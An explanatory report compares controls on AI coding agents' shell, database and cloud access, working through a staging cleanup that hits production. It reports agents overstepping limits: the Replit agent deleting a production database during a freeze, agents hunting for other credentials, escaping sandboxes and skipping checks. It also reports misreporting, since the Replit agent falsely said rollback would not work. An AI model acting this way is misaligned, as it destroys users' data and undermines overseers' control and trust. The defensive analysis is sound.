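# Controls on AI agents' database, shell and environment access to prevent operational failures

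## What an agent can reach, and four ways its work goes wrong

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses which tools to call and acts on the results. Software teams use agents to write code and, increasingly, to run commands on developers' machines, correct database records, rent servers and release new versions of websites. Agents doing this kind of work have deleted data and caused outages at companies with no attacker involved. An operational failure is unintended harm that an agent causes during an ordinary task. An access gate is a control that can refuse, delay or narrow an agent's action before it takes effect, and engineers disagree about which gates to trust.

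### The agent loop

A language model produces text and cannot run anything. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) explains that when people say a model uses a tool, the model "only proposes a tool call". A tool call is one requested action, such as a shell command, a database statement or a request to a cloud provider. An ordinary program around the model, called the harness, runs the call and adds the output to the text that the model receives next. The model then proposes another call or ends the loop by writing a closing message without one. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and notes that a single turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

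Because the harness stands between the proposal and the effect, there is always a moment at which something other than the model can refuse.

The loop also limits the model to the text in front of it. Codex opens a session with a message that gives the working directory and the type of shell, but neither shows whether a nearby database is live or a test copy. The OpenAI service that Xu and colleagues describe removes the middle of a long result and marks the gap. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation for its coding agent, warns that early instructions may disappear when the harness condenses a conversation to save space.

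### Shell, database and cloud

A shell is a program that runs typed commands. Codex's shell tool needs little more than a command, a directory to run it in and a time limit, but it can perform many kinds of action. Anthropic writes that Claude Code can use "Any command you could run" in the terminal. Database access means sending statements to a database server, either through a dedicated tool or through a client program in the shell. Deployment or cloud access means sending requests to a hosting company's programming interface, which can create, change or delete servers and their attached storage. On a developer's own machine, shell access usually provides database and cloud access too, because the developer's logins are stored there.

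A server permits or refuses a statement or request based on its identity, meaning the account it runs under and that account's permissions. A credential is a secret, such as a password, key or access token, that proves a caller may use an identity. A server that receives the right password cannot distinguish the developer from an agent that found the password in a file. OpenAI's hosted environment gives the model a placeholder instead of the secret, and a proxy substitutes the real value only in outgoing requests to approved destinations. This makes a leak less likely, but a request to an approved destination still carries all the credential's permissions.

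Production is the live system that customers use, and staging is the copy where a team tests changes first. A deployment puts a version of the code and its configuration into one of these environments. Staging is useful only to the extent that it resembles production, with the same table names and commands, but that resemblance also makes the two easy to confuse.

### Statements that change rows and statements that change structure

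A relational database stores data in tables made of rows. Some statements act on rows and leave the table itself in place, while others act on the whole table.

| Statement | Effect | Right it needs in PostgreSQL | Does a rollback reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPDATE | Overwrites values in the rows that match a condition | UPDATE | Yes |
| DELETE | Removes the rows that match a condition | DELETE | Yes |
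| TRUNCATE | Removes every row at once | TRUNCATE | In PostgreSQL yes, in MySQL no |
| DROP TABLE | Removes the table itself, with its indexes and rules | Ownership of the table or its schema, or superuser status | In PostgreSQL yes, in MySQL no |

A rollback cancels a transaction, which is a group of statements, but only until the client makes it final with a commit. The distinction between the two groups is not always clear. A DELETE with no condition removes every row and leaves a "valid but empty table", as PostgreSQL's *DELETE* page describes it, so for the customer whose order has vanished it is as bad as a TRUNCATE. MySQL classes TRUNCATE as a structural statement because it drops and recreates the table, which commits at once. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) applied the same scripted mistakes to several database products and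 found that they also differed on DROP. PostgreSQL restored the table on rollback, but MySQL did not.

The distinction matters for access control because applications rarely need structural statements in their daily work, so these are easy to withhold. In PostgreSQL, the right to drop a table comes with owning it and cannot be granted separately, according to PostgreSQL's *Privileges* page. An agent using a non-owner's account therefore cannot drop the table. UPDATE and DELETE are harder to withhold because most applications need them routinely.

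### Four kinds of failure

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) reports 547 confirmed safety failures among 16,586 issues on the public GitHub pages of AI coding tools and models, and rates 326 of them high or critical in severity. People file such issues when something has gone wrong, so these figures don't give a failure rate. The failures varied enough to need 33 categories, but a coarser division into four is more useful for deciding where to stop a failure.

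Unconstrained execution is a destructive or far-reaching action that the task did not require and nothing limited. For example, a developer asks an agent to fix a failing build. The agent assumes some old files are the cause and deletes the whole folder, including three days of work that had no other copy. Al Hasan and Biswas labelled 134 of their 547 incidents as destructive operations.

A wrong-target action is a valid command that uses the wrong environment, path, record or amount. For example, an agent asked to refund order 1042 refunds order 1024 instead.

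A stale deployment is a release or an infrastructure change made from outdated code, configuration or recorded state. Recorded state is the list that some deployment tools keep of the servers they have created. If the list is out of date, the tool may create or destroy the wrong ones. For example, a manager asks an agent to publish a new price list, and the agent builds the site from a week-old copy of the code. This brings back a bug that the team fixed on Monday.

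The last kind, the silent data error, is a wrong change or result that raises no error. For example, an analyst asks an agent to convert all prices from dollars to euros. The job stops halfway, the agent restarts it from the beginning, and half the prices are converted twice. Only ten of the 547 incidents are labeled data corruption, but that is probably a poor guide to how common silent errors are, because users report what they notice. In 86 incidents, the agent claimed to have done or checked something with no evidence that it had, which can make errors harder to notice.

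One incident can belong to more than one kind, but a gate needs different information to catch each kind. For unconstrained execution, it must check what the user authorised. For a wrong-target action it must check where the command will take effect, for a stale deployment whether the code or record is still current, and for a silent data error how the result compares with the correct one.

All four failures described in this section can happen without an attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. It may be overeager and go further than the user would approve to get the job done. It may make an honest mistake, such as treating a shared resource as a test one. Someone may have planted instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads, an attack known as prompt injection. Or the model may pursue a goal of its own,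 which Anthropic says it does not currently see in practice. Operational failures come from overeagerness and honest mistakes. A filter that searches incoming text for planted instructions does not prevent these failures, because they don't involve planted instructions.

### "Clean up staging"

Suppose a small shop runs one PostgreSQL server with two databases on it, one for production and one for staging. Both have a table called orders. A settings file in the project folder holds the address and password for the database. Some weeks ago a developer pointed it at production to look into a customer's complaint, and forgot to change it back. Now a user types "clean up staging". The agent reads the settings file, connects, lists the tables and proposes this:

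```
DELETE FROM orders WHERE created_at < '2026-11-01';
```

PostgreSQL's *Overview* of managing databases explains that a connection reaches only the database the client named when it connected. The statement is therefore identical in both environments, and the connection alone determines which orders it deletes.

The model might catch this itself. A harmless query would return the name of the current database, and the rows could also reveal the mistake, since test tables seldom contain orders from this morning with real street addresses. "Clean up" is also ambiguous. It could mean deleting last month's test orders, every row, or the database itself, and a careful model would check with the user. In a similar case from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning parallel versions of the code, and the agent targeted those on the shared server when the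 user may have meant only local copies.

If the harness is set to ask for approval, a person reviews the command next. In its manual mode, Claude Code shows a permission prompt, a request to approve one action, before every shell command. Here the prompt shows a deletion from orders over a connection whose address is in the settings file. Someone who remembers the customer's complaint would refuse, but someone who has just asked for a cleanup would take the deletion to be the cleanup they requested.

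An automatic check could replace the person. A denylist, a list of command patterns that are always refused, might cover DROP, TRUNCATE and any DELETE without a condition, but this DELETE has a condition, so it passes. If the shop extends the list to every DELETE, the agent can no longer clean staging either. A command classifier is a second model that can check each proposed action against the user's request. Anthropic instructs its classifier that a vague "clean up" does not authorise a mass deletion, so it might well block this one. It would do so without any information about production, because that is in the settings file, and the file's contents are a tool output. Anthropic shows the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but no outputs, to keep planted instructions from influencing its decisions.

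The server then checks only which account sent the statement. PostgreSQL defines accounts for the whole server and by default lets each one connect to every database on it, but grants no rights over tables. If the shop had given the agent an account with rights only in staging, the agent could still connect to production, but the DELETE would fail. But the settings file holds the login of the shop's own application, which deletes production orders as part of its normal work, so the server runs the DELETE.

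Kaya and colleagues scripted a version of this error, running a staging cleanup against production on PostgreSQL, MySQL and MariaDB. On all three, the cleanup got past the vendors' recommended least-privilege setup (least privilege means giving an identity only the permissions its task needs), a denylist, and the two combined. The restricted account could still change rows in both environments, so the result is evidence against blocking dangerous statements as a remedy for this error, but it doesn't show how well a separate account for each environment would work.

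A sandbox uses the operating system or a virtual machine to limit which files and network addresses a process can reach. It would protect the developer's laptop from a stray command. It would not protect the orders, because the staging and production databases share a network address, so a rule that lets the agent reach staging also lets it reach production. If the databases were on separate servers, the sandbox could allow access to staging and block production. The agent might still reach production through a tool that the sandbox doesn't cover. Bolin points out that Codex's sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool, so a database tool that the user has added from elsewhere runs outside it.

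To recover its data, the shop needs a backup. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, but Anthropic says these checkpoints cannot undo actions on databases or deployments. In scripted tests by Kaya and colleagues, the vendors' minimum backup setup restored every protected row that a mistake had destroyed, including in this case, but the backup was fresh and no orders had come in since it was taken. Recovery is harder in a live shop. Point-in-time recovery restores a database to a chosen moment from a backup and a log of later changes, but PostgreSQL can do this only for all the databases on a server together. Restoring production to 10:41 would therefore also restore staging to 10:41 and drop every later order, unless someone restores to a second machine and copies the missing rows across by hand.

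People disagree about which of these points to rely on most. Kaya and colleagues observe that most discussion has been about the agent, either whether the model should have avoided the mistake or what the software around it should have blocked. They consider the database itself a possible cause too. Others would start with the credential, or assume that some mistakes will always get through and focus on undoing them. The next six sections make the case for each point in the order the shop's request reached them, starting with the model.

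## The case for better models and clearer instructions

A single query for the name of the database would have saved the shop's orders. People who prioritize improving the model cite examples like this. They argue that if a model works out what the user wants and checks the facts its plan depends on, it never proposes the harmful command, so later controls have nothing to block.

### Judgement instead of a list

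Whether a command does harm often depends on facts that its text doesn't contain. In one entry in Anthropic's internal incident log, a user typed "cancel my job", and the agent searched a cluster of computers, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have been someone else's. In another entry, a deployment failed its preliminary check, and the agent retried it with an option that skips the check. Cancelling jobs is routine, and engineers sometimes have good reason to skip a check, so no list of forbidden commands could separate the good uses from the bad ones. That depends on what the user meant and whose job it was, which a model that understood the request would either know or ask about.

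Good judgement also helps where nobody has set up any other protection. A developer who never created a separate staging account, or never tested a backup, still benefits from an agent that stops to check. These checks need not interrupt people often, since a model that recognises a safe deletion can go ahead without asking.

The other gates also depend partly on the model's judgement. When an agent in Anthropic's log met a login error, it began searching settings files for other access tokens. A model with this habit tries to work around a refusal. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) point out in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* that more capable models are better at finding ways out of a sandbox, so it increasingly matters whether they try.

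### Written rules and training

Writing instructions is the cheaper way to improve an agent's choices. A system prompt is text that the company running an agent puts before the user's messages. Many coding agents also read standing rules from a file in the project folder, named AGENTS.md for Codex and CLAUDE.md for Claude Code. The harness adds both to the model's input, so a team can write "never run migrations on production" once instead of repeating it in every request. (A migration is a scripted change to a database's structure.) Instructions can also set conditions that no database permission can express, such as waiting until a particular colleague has approved a plan.

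All of this depends on how well the model follows written instructions, which companies train it to do. OpenAI trains its models to follow a confirmation policy, a written statement of which actions need the user's approval, and lets developers supply their own. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on its pre-release tests, says that when operating a computer, the flagship GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 out of 1 on confirming financial transactions and 0.93 on a general set of actions.

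Training can also target the destructive behaviour directly. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader only runs the software's tests, a model that deletes a user's unfinished work while getting the tests to pass still receives full marks. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that current training may favour correct code for this reason, while respect for a developer's constraints is harder to measure. One remedy is to design training tasks in which the model could destroy something worth keeping, and to lower the score if it does.

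OpenAI has recently begun to rely less on prompts and more on training to discourage its models from overwriting users' data. It used to test and release its models with extra cautious prompts for this purpose. It trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting without those prompts, so that the model could also work more independently.

### Scores from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's test of destructive actions gives a model a task in an environment where the testers have planted user changes and data that a careless agent would overwrite. One score records whether the model left them alone. A combined score also requires it to complete the task correctly.

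| Model | Avoided overwriting | Avoided overwriting and completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

If these scores are shares of tasks, Sol overwrote something in 17% of them, against 12% for GPT-5.5. The testers set these traps deliberately, so the figures are weak evidence of how often ordinary users lose data. GPT-5.5's score may also include the effect of the cautious prompts, in which case training replaced most of that effect but not all. Avoidance alone is a slightly odd measure, because an agent that never touches the files can't overwrite them. Sol and GPT-5.5 tie on the combined score.

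Terra and Luna are smaller and cheaper than Sol and do worse on both scores, which fits the idea that better models are more careful. GPT-5.6 as a whole fits it less well. In OpenAI's tests on coding tasks, it went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely, and The Decoder reported that it had deleted files "in a handful" of real cases. But OpenAI reports in the system card for GPT-6 Astra, the next generation, that the model is significantly less likely than Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that lose data, in realistic browsing and office environments.

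Anthropic has evaluated the same behaviour in two ways. One evaluation, listed in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, uses a synthetic backend, a simulated system with nothing real at stake. The other uses resampling, in which a model picks up a recorded Claude Code session partway through and writes its own continuation. Resampling starts from situations that came up in people's work, which testers may find hard to invent.

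Anthropic writes in the card for the later Claude Mythos 5 that the model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic's analyses of the model's internal workings indicate that it is "aware that these actions are transgressive" while it takes them. This challenges the case for judgement, which assumes that a model that understands the user's wishes will respect them. Here the model apparently understood those wishes and acted against them anyway. If that reading is right, a more capable model won't solve the problem by itself, and the improvement has to come from training the model to act on what it already understands.

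There is good evidence that such an improvement is possible. Siren, a test that O'Rahilly and Kaviani built at Anthropic, gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and places something outside the sandbox that would help finish the task. Recent Claude models reach outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but they go on to misbehave far less often than earlier models did. Pogorelec (2026) reported in the Help Net Security article *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside a weakened sandbox in 39% of scenarios, while Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, did so in 3.1%. The 3.1% figure probably excludes cases where the model only looked outside, which would explain why it is so far below a fifth.

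Instructions also seem to help. O’Rahilly and Kaviani tried several simple measures at deployment, including describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, and these reduced how often models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%. This suggests that models sometimes did so because they had not been told clearly where the boundary was.

However, a model that recognises tests may behave better in them than in real use. Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to say it suspected a test, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Monitoring real work partly avoids this problem. In the card for the previous version, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic puts unwanted actions at fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single responses from the model). Even at that low rate, a company whose agents produced a million completions a day could see up to a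 hundred unwanted actions daily, though far from all of them would be destructive.

### Replit's code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was trying out the coding agent of Replit, an app-building platform. His project was under a "code and action freeze", which should have kept the production system unchanged, and the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. It deleted the production database anyway. Fortune, drawing on Lemkin's posts, reported that this wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

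When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had run unauthorised commands and had panicked when its queries came back empty. The model generated this explanation after the event, so it isn't good evidence of what caused the deletion. The agent then falsely told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier state, would not work in this case. Lemkin recovered the data himself. He later told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's account instead of relying on it.

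Many companies enforce a freeze with a setting in their deployment system that blocks changes from everyone. Lemkin's freeze evidently had no such setting, since the agent's commands went through. The instruction may well have made a deletion less likely, but it could only influence what the model proposed, not what the database would accept. It also could not make the agent's reports true, and a user who believed the report about rollback might have given up on data that was still recoverable.

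Replit responded mostly by changing its platform. Amjad Masad, its chief executive, wrote that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible". The company began automatically separating development and production databases, improved its rollback system, and started work on a planning-only mode that lets users discuss changes with the agent without risk to their code. Of these changes, the planning-only mode is closest to the freeze Lemkin thought he had, because the platform would enforce it whatever the model proposed.

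The Replit case shows that an agent can ignore a written instruction, but not how often this happens, because nobody posts about the code freezes that agents obey. It therefore doesn't show that written instructions are useless. Models have also changed a great deal since mid-2025. Researchers have rerun the Replit case on current models, and the later comparison of models and their surroundings covers the results.

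### Broken constraints in 20,574 sessions

Tang and colleagues studied a much larger sample of ordinary work, 20,574 coding-agent sessions from September 2024 to April 2026 whose developers had made the logs public. A language model, GPT-5.4, searched each session for breakdowns that the developer had corrected or objected to. A second pass removed nearly half of the reported breakdowns because the conversation didn't support them, leaving 16,118. Two experts then checked a random 200 of these and judged about 93% genuine.

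The most common complaint was that the agent had broken an explicit constraint, which happened in 38.33% of episodes. Some constraints concerned working style. For example, one agent kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told it to stop. In a more serious example, an agent expanded a minimal change, allowing empty values in a single database column, into a full migration. In the more severe cases, agents ran destructive commands without authorisation, including changes to cloud servers that put users' data at risk.

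Clearer wording would probably not have prevented most of these violations. The study attributes 73.68% of them to the agent not following an instruction it had clearly received, although the researchers also used that label when no more specific cause fitted. Wording matters more for the 26.95% of episodes in which the agent misread what the developer wanted. In 44.10% of those, the developer had left an important detail out of the request and the agent had filled the gap with a plausible guess.

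Like the GitHub issues that Al Hasan and Biswas collected, these episodes are complaints, so the percentages don't give the chance that an agent will break a given rule. They also don't show that agents broke more rules in one setting than in another. Constraint violations made up 49.49% of episodes when developers ran agents from the command line and 32.26% when they worked inside a code editor. But developers on the command line complained less often overall, 0.051 times per message against 0.132. That works out to roughly 2.5 complaints about violations per hundred messages on the command line and 4 in the editor.

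Between February 2025 and April 2026, the overall rate of complaints per message fell, while the share about broken constraints rose. Agents seem to have improved faster at writing code than at following developers' instructions, as one would expect if training mostly rewards passing tests. Constraint violations may still have become rarer in absolute terms. The sessions end before the release of Mythos 5.2, so they can't show whether its better test results carry over to ordinary work.

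Most episodes did little damage. In 90.50%, the only harm was wasted effort or lost trust, and in 8.44% the agent damaged something that was easy to restore. Only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, and in most of these the agent crossed an explicit limit on its authority. One agent finalised a release without confirmation, and another rewrote a project's version history and deleted work the developer had not yet saved to it. These counts are rough because GPT-5.4's severity ratings matched the experts' in only 64% of a test sample.

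Tang and colleagues warn against treating the low damage as evidence that agents are safe on their own. Of the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected in 91.49% and corrected itself unprompted in 2.99%. The method exaggerates this gap because it only captures episodes to which a developer reacted, and developers have no reason to object when an agent quietly fixes its own mistake. Still, these developers were watching the agents and intervening, and the researchers doubt that such continuous review can keep up as agents take on longer tasks in the background.

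## The case for asking a person first

In the coding sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, agents corrected most of their visible mistakes only after a developer objected. Supporters of human approval want the developer to be able to object before a command runs. They argue mainly that people know things an agent cannot look up. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *Waypoint*, interviewed ten software practitioners about reviewing agents' plans, and one said that some constraints existed only "in someone's head". The shop's developer, for example, might remember pointing the settings file at production.

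A person can also explain what they meant by a request. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its command classifier had let through and found that the classifier had usually detected the danger but was wrong about whether the user had agreed to it. Asking the user would have settled this. People can also refuse a command because it looks odd, even if no rule forbids it. Someone who may be held responsible for an outage has a reason to check commands carefully.

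In a survey of 203 users of coding agents, 65% wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval*). The respondents' most common safeguard, at 63%, was requiring approval or a warning before risky actions.

### Prompts, plans and sign-off

A permission prompt covers one command, though many harnesses also offer "don't ask again", which turns one answer into a standing rule. A refusal stops only that command, so the agent may try to reach the same goal another way. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports an interview with a developer who had refused several requests from Codex. The agent then stopped asking and kept working, and the developer could not tell whether it was still respecting those refusals.

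With plan approval, the person makes one larger decision at the start. In the plan modes of Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, the agent explores the code, then writes down which files it intends to change and how. The person can send the plan back for revision repeatedly before letting the work begin. This helps catch misunderstandings about what the user wants. It is less effective at preventing the agent from acting on the wrong target, because a plan only describes what the agent intends to do. "Delete last month's test orders from staging" is a good plan for the shop, but the agent could still carry it out on production. Felder and colleagues also cite research showing that agents frequently depart from their plans.

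Two-person sign-off requires someone other than the requester to approve a change. For code, this is usually a pull request, a proposed change that the hosting service won't merge until a colleague accepts it. Deployment systems can hold back a release in the same way. The colleague sees the change fresh, and one tired person cannot approve it alone. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, half the developers required extra human review for high-risk changes. But sign-off only covers changes made through the system that enforces it. The shop's agent sent its DELETE straight to the database, so a rule about pull requests would not have applied.

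### One dangerous prompt, 1,053 testers

The most direct evidence against permission prompts comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announced in August that a classifier would replace most prompts by default. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

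Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command (13.6%). The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also gives the number that only one of them caught, from which the rest of the comparison follows:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, points out that the classifier still let 11% through. The table suggests that asking a person as well would have helped little, since the testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed.

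Testers also caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session, refusing about 17% of those that appeared early but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who reached a fiftieth prompt may have been quicker to click from the start. Still, the drop is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people who face many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve.

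According to Anthropic's usage figures, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts switched off. About 62% of users have at some point either switched prompts off or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents.

### Would people do better on their own systems?

The 97% approval rate by itself is weak evidence of careless review, because a perfectly careful reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. The experiment is much better evidence because it included a planted dangerous command, which a careful reviewer would have rejected.

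But the testers lacked most of what makes a person worth asking. They were not working on their own code, had no business context, and would not have to answer for a lost database. Developers guarding their own production systems would probably do better, though it is hard to say how much. Unfamiliar code only partly explains the testers' poor performance, because recognising a clearly dangerous command takes little context. Low stakes seem a more likely explanation.

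Anthropic also sells the product whose new default the study supports and has a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. It reports that adopters on its business plans ship about 25% more pull requests with the classifier. Even so, it advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. In its earlier account of the classifier, it called switching to it "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

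Anthropic's comparison of real sessions partly answers the objection about artificial conditions. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, comparable to deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. However, users chose their own mode, and some may have kept the prompts on because their work was riskier, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

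### Approval fatigue in other studies

People do much better when they expect danger. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. Many of the threats imitated an attacker stealing secrets, but some were obviously destructive, such as a command to erase the whole disk, and players missed only 11.7% of those. About a third of the commands in the game were threats, and the players knew they were being tested. The players and commands differed from Anthropic's, but the contrast suggests most of Anthropic's testers could have recognised the danger if they had been looking for it.

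In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people who did not work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, with no attacker involved. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of these. They had few decisions to make, each described in plain language, and unwanted actions came up often.

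A second group in Yan's study first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, but when prompted about the excess actions, they approved two-thirds, compared with 40% among people who saw every action. The two groups did not see exactly the same prompts, so the reason for the gap is unclear, but choosing "ask" evidently did not make people cautious later. Both groups felt about equally in control.

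Developers report mixed habits when reviewing agents' permission requests. Of the 107 practitioners who answered the permission questions in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. About three-quarters said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, where care matters most. Self-reports probably overstate how careful people are, though.

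Knowing the risks doesn't seem to help much either. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices involving agents said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents. Developers who reviewed code carefully were only slightly more careful with actions, with 61% often approving at least one type without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. Some of these approvals were surely reasonable, since many actions are harmless, but a team can't assume that its best code reviewers also read the approval prompts.

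If a reviewer's attention is limited, asking them to approve every action may be less safe than asking about only some. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who tires and found that safety was highest when only some actions were sent for review. The simulation used 125 coding-agent actions and no human subjects, so it illustrates the idea but doesn't establish how many prompts are too many.

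### Fewer and larger decisions

The 39% rejection rate for plans fits this idea. Users see a plan once, before the work starts, and evidently read enough of it to object. Their reasons are less clear. Someone may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, which is little evidence that they would notice a dangerous step.

Other evidence on plans is less encouraging. Six of the ten practitioners whom Felder and colleagues interviewed skimmed plans, limited their reading time or simply approved them, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. One spent under five minutes on a plan but checked the resulting code line by line. Checking afterwards is sensible when the work is easy to discard, but it cannot stop an agent from deleting a table. Felder and colleagues also cite a deployment at another company, where engineers approved 82% of plans. They built a tool that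 breaks a plan into editable parts and shows its assumptions. The 16 developers who compared it with existing plan modes felt more in control with the tool but took longer to review plans.

Second reviewers can become less attentive too. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests on public projects. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the share they approved rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over those months, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify part of the rise. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers so that nobody handles too many agent changes. Open-source code review is only a rough guide to production sign-off,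 where a mistake usually does more harm.

### What an approval request should show

Even an attentive person needs to know what a command will do before approving it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. A command such as `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but its effects depend on what the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 290 public reports of agents misusing files, a minority of them about attacks. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of the 290. In 80 of those 105, the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not make the command's effect clear (some reports had both problems).

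Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much reviewers benefit from better information in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. They split 80 volunteers among four versions of an approval screen and had each person judge six harmless and six unsafe requests. Planted instructions had misled the agent in the unsafe cases, but the reviewer's task would be the same if the agent had made the mistake without them.

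| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action and its details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated in one place | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

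Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The last step only rearranged them, and with 20 people per screen, its effect could be due to chance.

For operational failures, the facts that matter most are the target, the scope and whether anyone can undo the action. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether a rollback is possible and by what means, with stronger warnings where it isn't. A useful request for the shop's cleanup might look like this:

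```
You asked for:  clean up staging
Command:        DELETE FROM orders WHERE created_at < '2026-11-01'
Target:         database shop_production
Scope:          48,210 of 51,305 rows
Undo:           not after commit; last backup 02:00 today
```

An ordinary prompt would show only the second line. In this one, the conflict between the first and third lines would be hard to miss. The harness can get the target and the row count by running two harmless queries before it asks. It should not take them from the agent's description, which would be wrong if the agent had mistaken another database for staging.

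People spent 33 seconds on Hossain and colleagues' fullest request screen. At that rate, a hundred requests would take 55 minutes. That is too long for routine shell commands, but 33 seconds is little time to spend on each of the few changes a day that could destroy production data.

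## The case for an automatic check on each command

People cannot spend half a minute on every command, so those who favour automatic checks want a program to read them all. A program doesn't tire, and unlike the testers in Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked dangerous commands at the same rate late in a session as early on. A program can also apply an organisation's rules to everyone in it. Garner Health used central settings to give all 550 employees Claude Code's auto mode, in which a command classifier replaces most permission prompts.

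Anthropic also uses auto mode internally and has described some of the actions it stopped. In one long session, an agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (small groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of processors during training jobs. In another, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to use a role with full control of the cloud account.

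### Fixed rules

The simplest automatic check compares a command with a denylist, or with an allowlist of commands that may run without review. Amp's *How We Think About Permissions*, the documentation for another coding agent, gives a two-rule example for people who want almost no interruptions. The agent asks before any command whose text looks like a mass deletion of files, and runs everything else. Rules like these take almost no compute, and anyone can read the list to see what the check will do.

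Lists of blocked commands match text, while the harm comes from a command's effect. Shells and databases offer many ways to write the same deletion, and any list will miss some of them. Even an agent that isn't trying to get around the list may put a deletion in a short script for convenience, and the list then applies only to the command that starts the script. Text matching also blocks harmless commands, such as a search of the project's documentation for the phrase "drop table".

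The problem with allowlists is that people make them too broad. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands. Many of these rules allowed any command, or any script in a language such as Python, and Anthropic considers the two essentially the same.

A hook is a program that the harness runs before each tool call and that can block the call. It can do more than match text. *Destructive Command Defence in Depth* (2026) describes cc-safety-net, a hook for seven coding agents including Codex and Claude Code. It parses each command to work out what it would do, and also examines any commands nested inside it. In strict mode it blocks anything it cannot parse. This catches many of the alternative spellings, but even perfect parsing would not show which database the shop's DELETE was about to reach. Someone would have to write a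 hook that looked that up.

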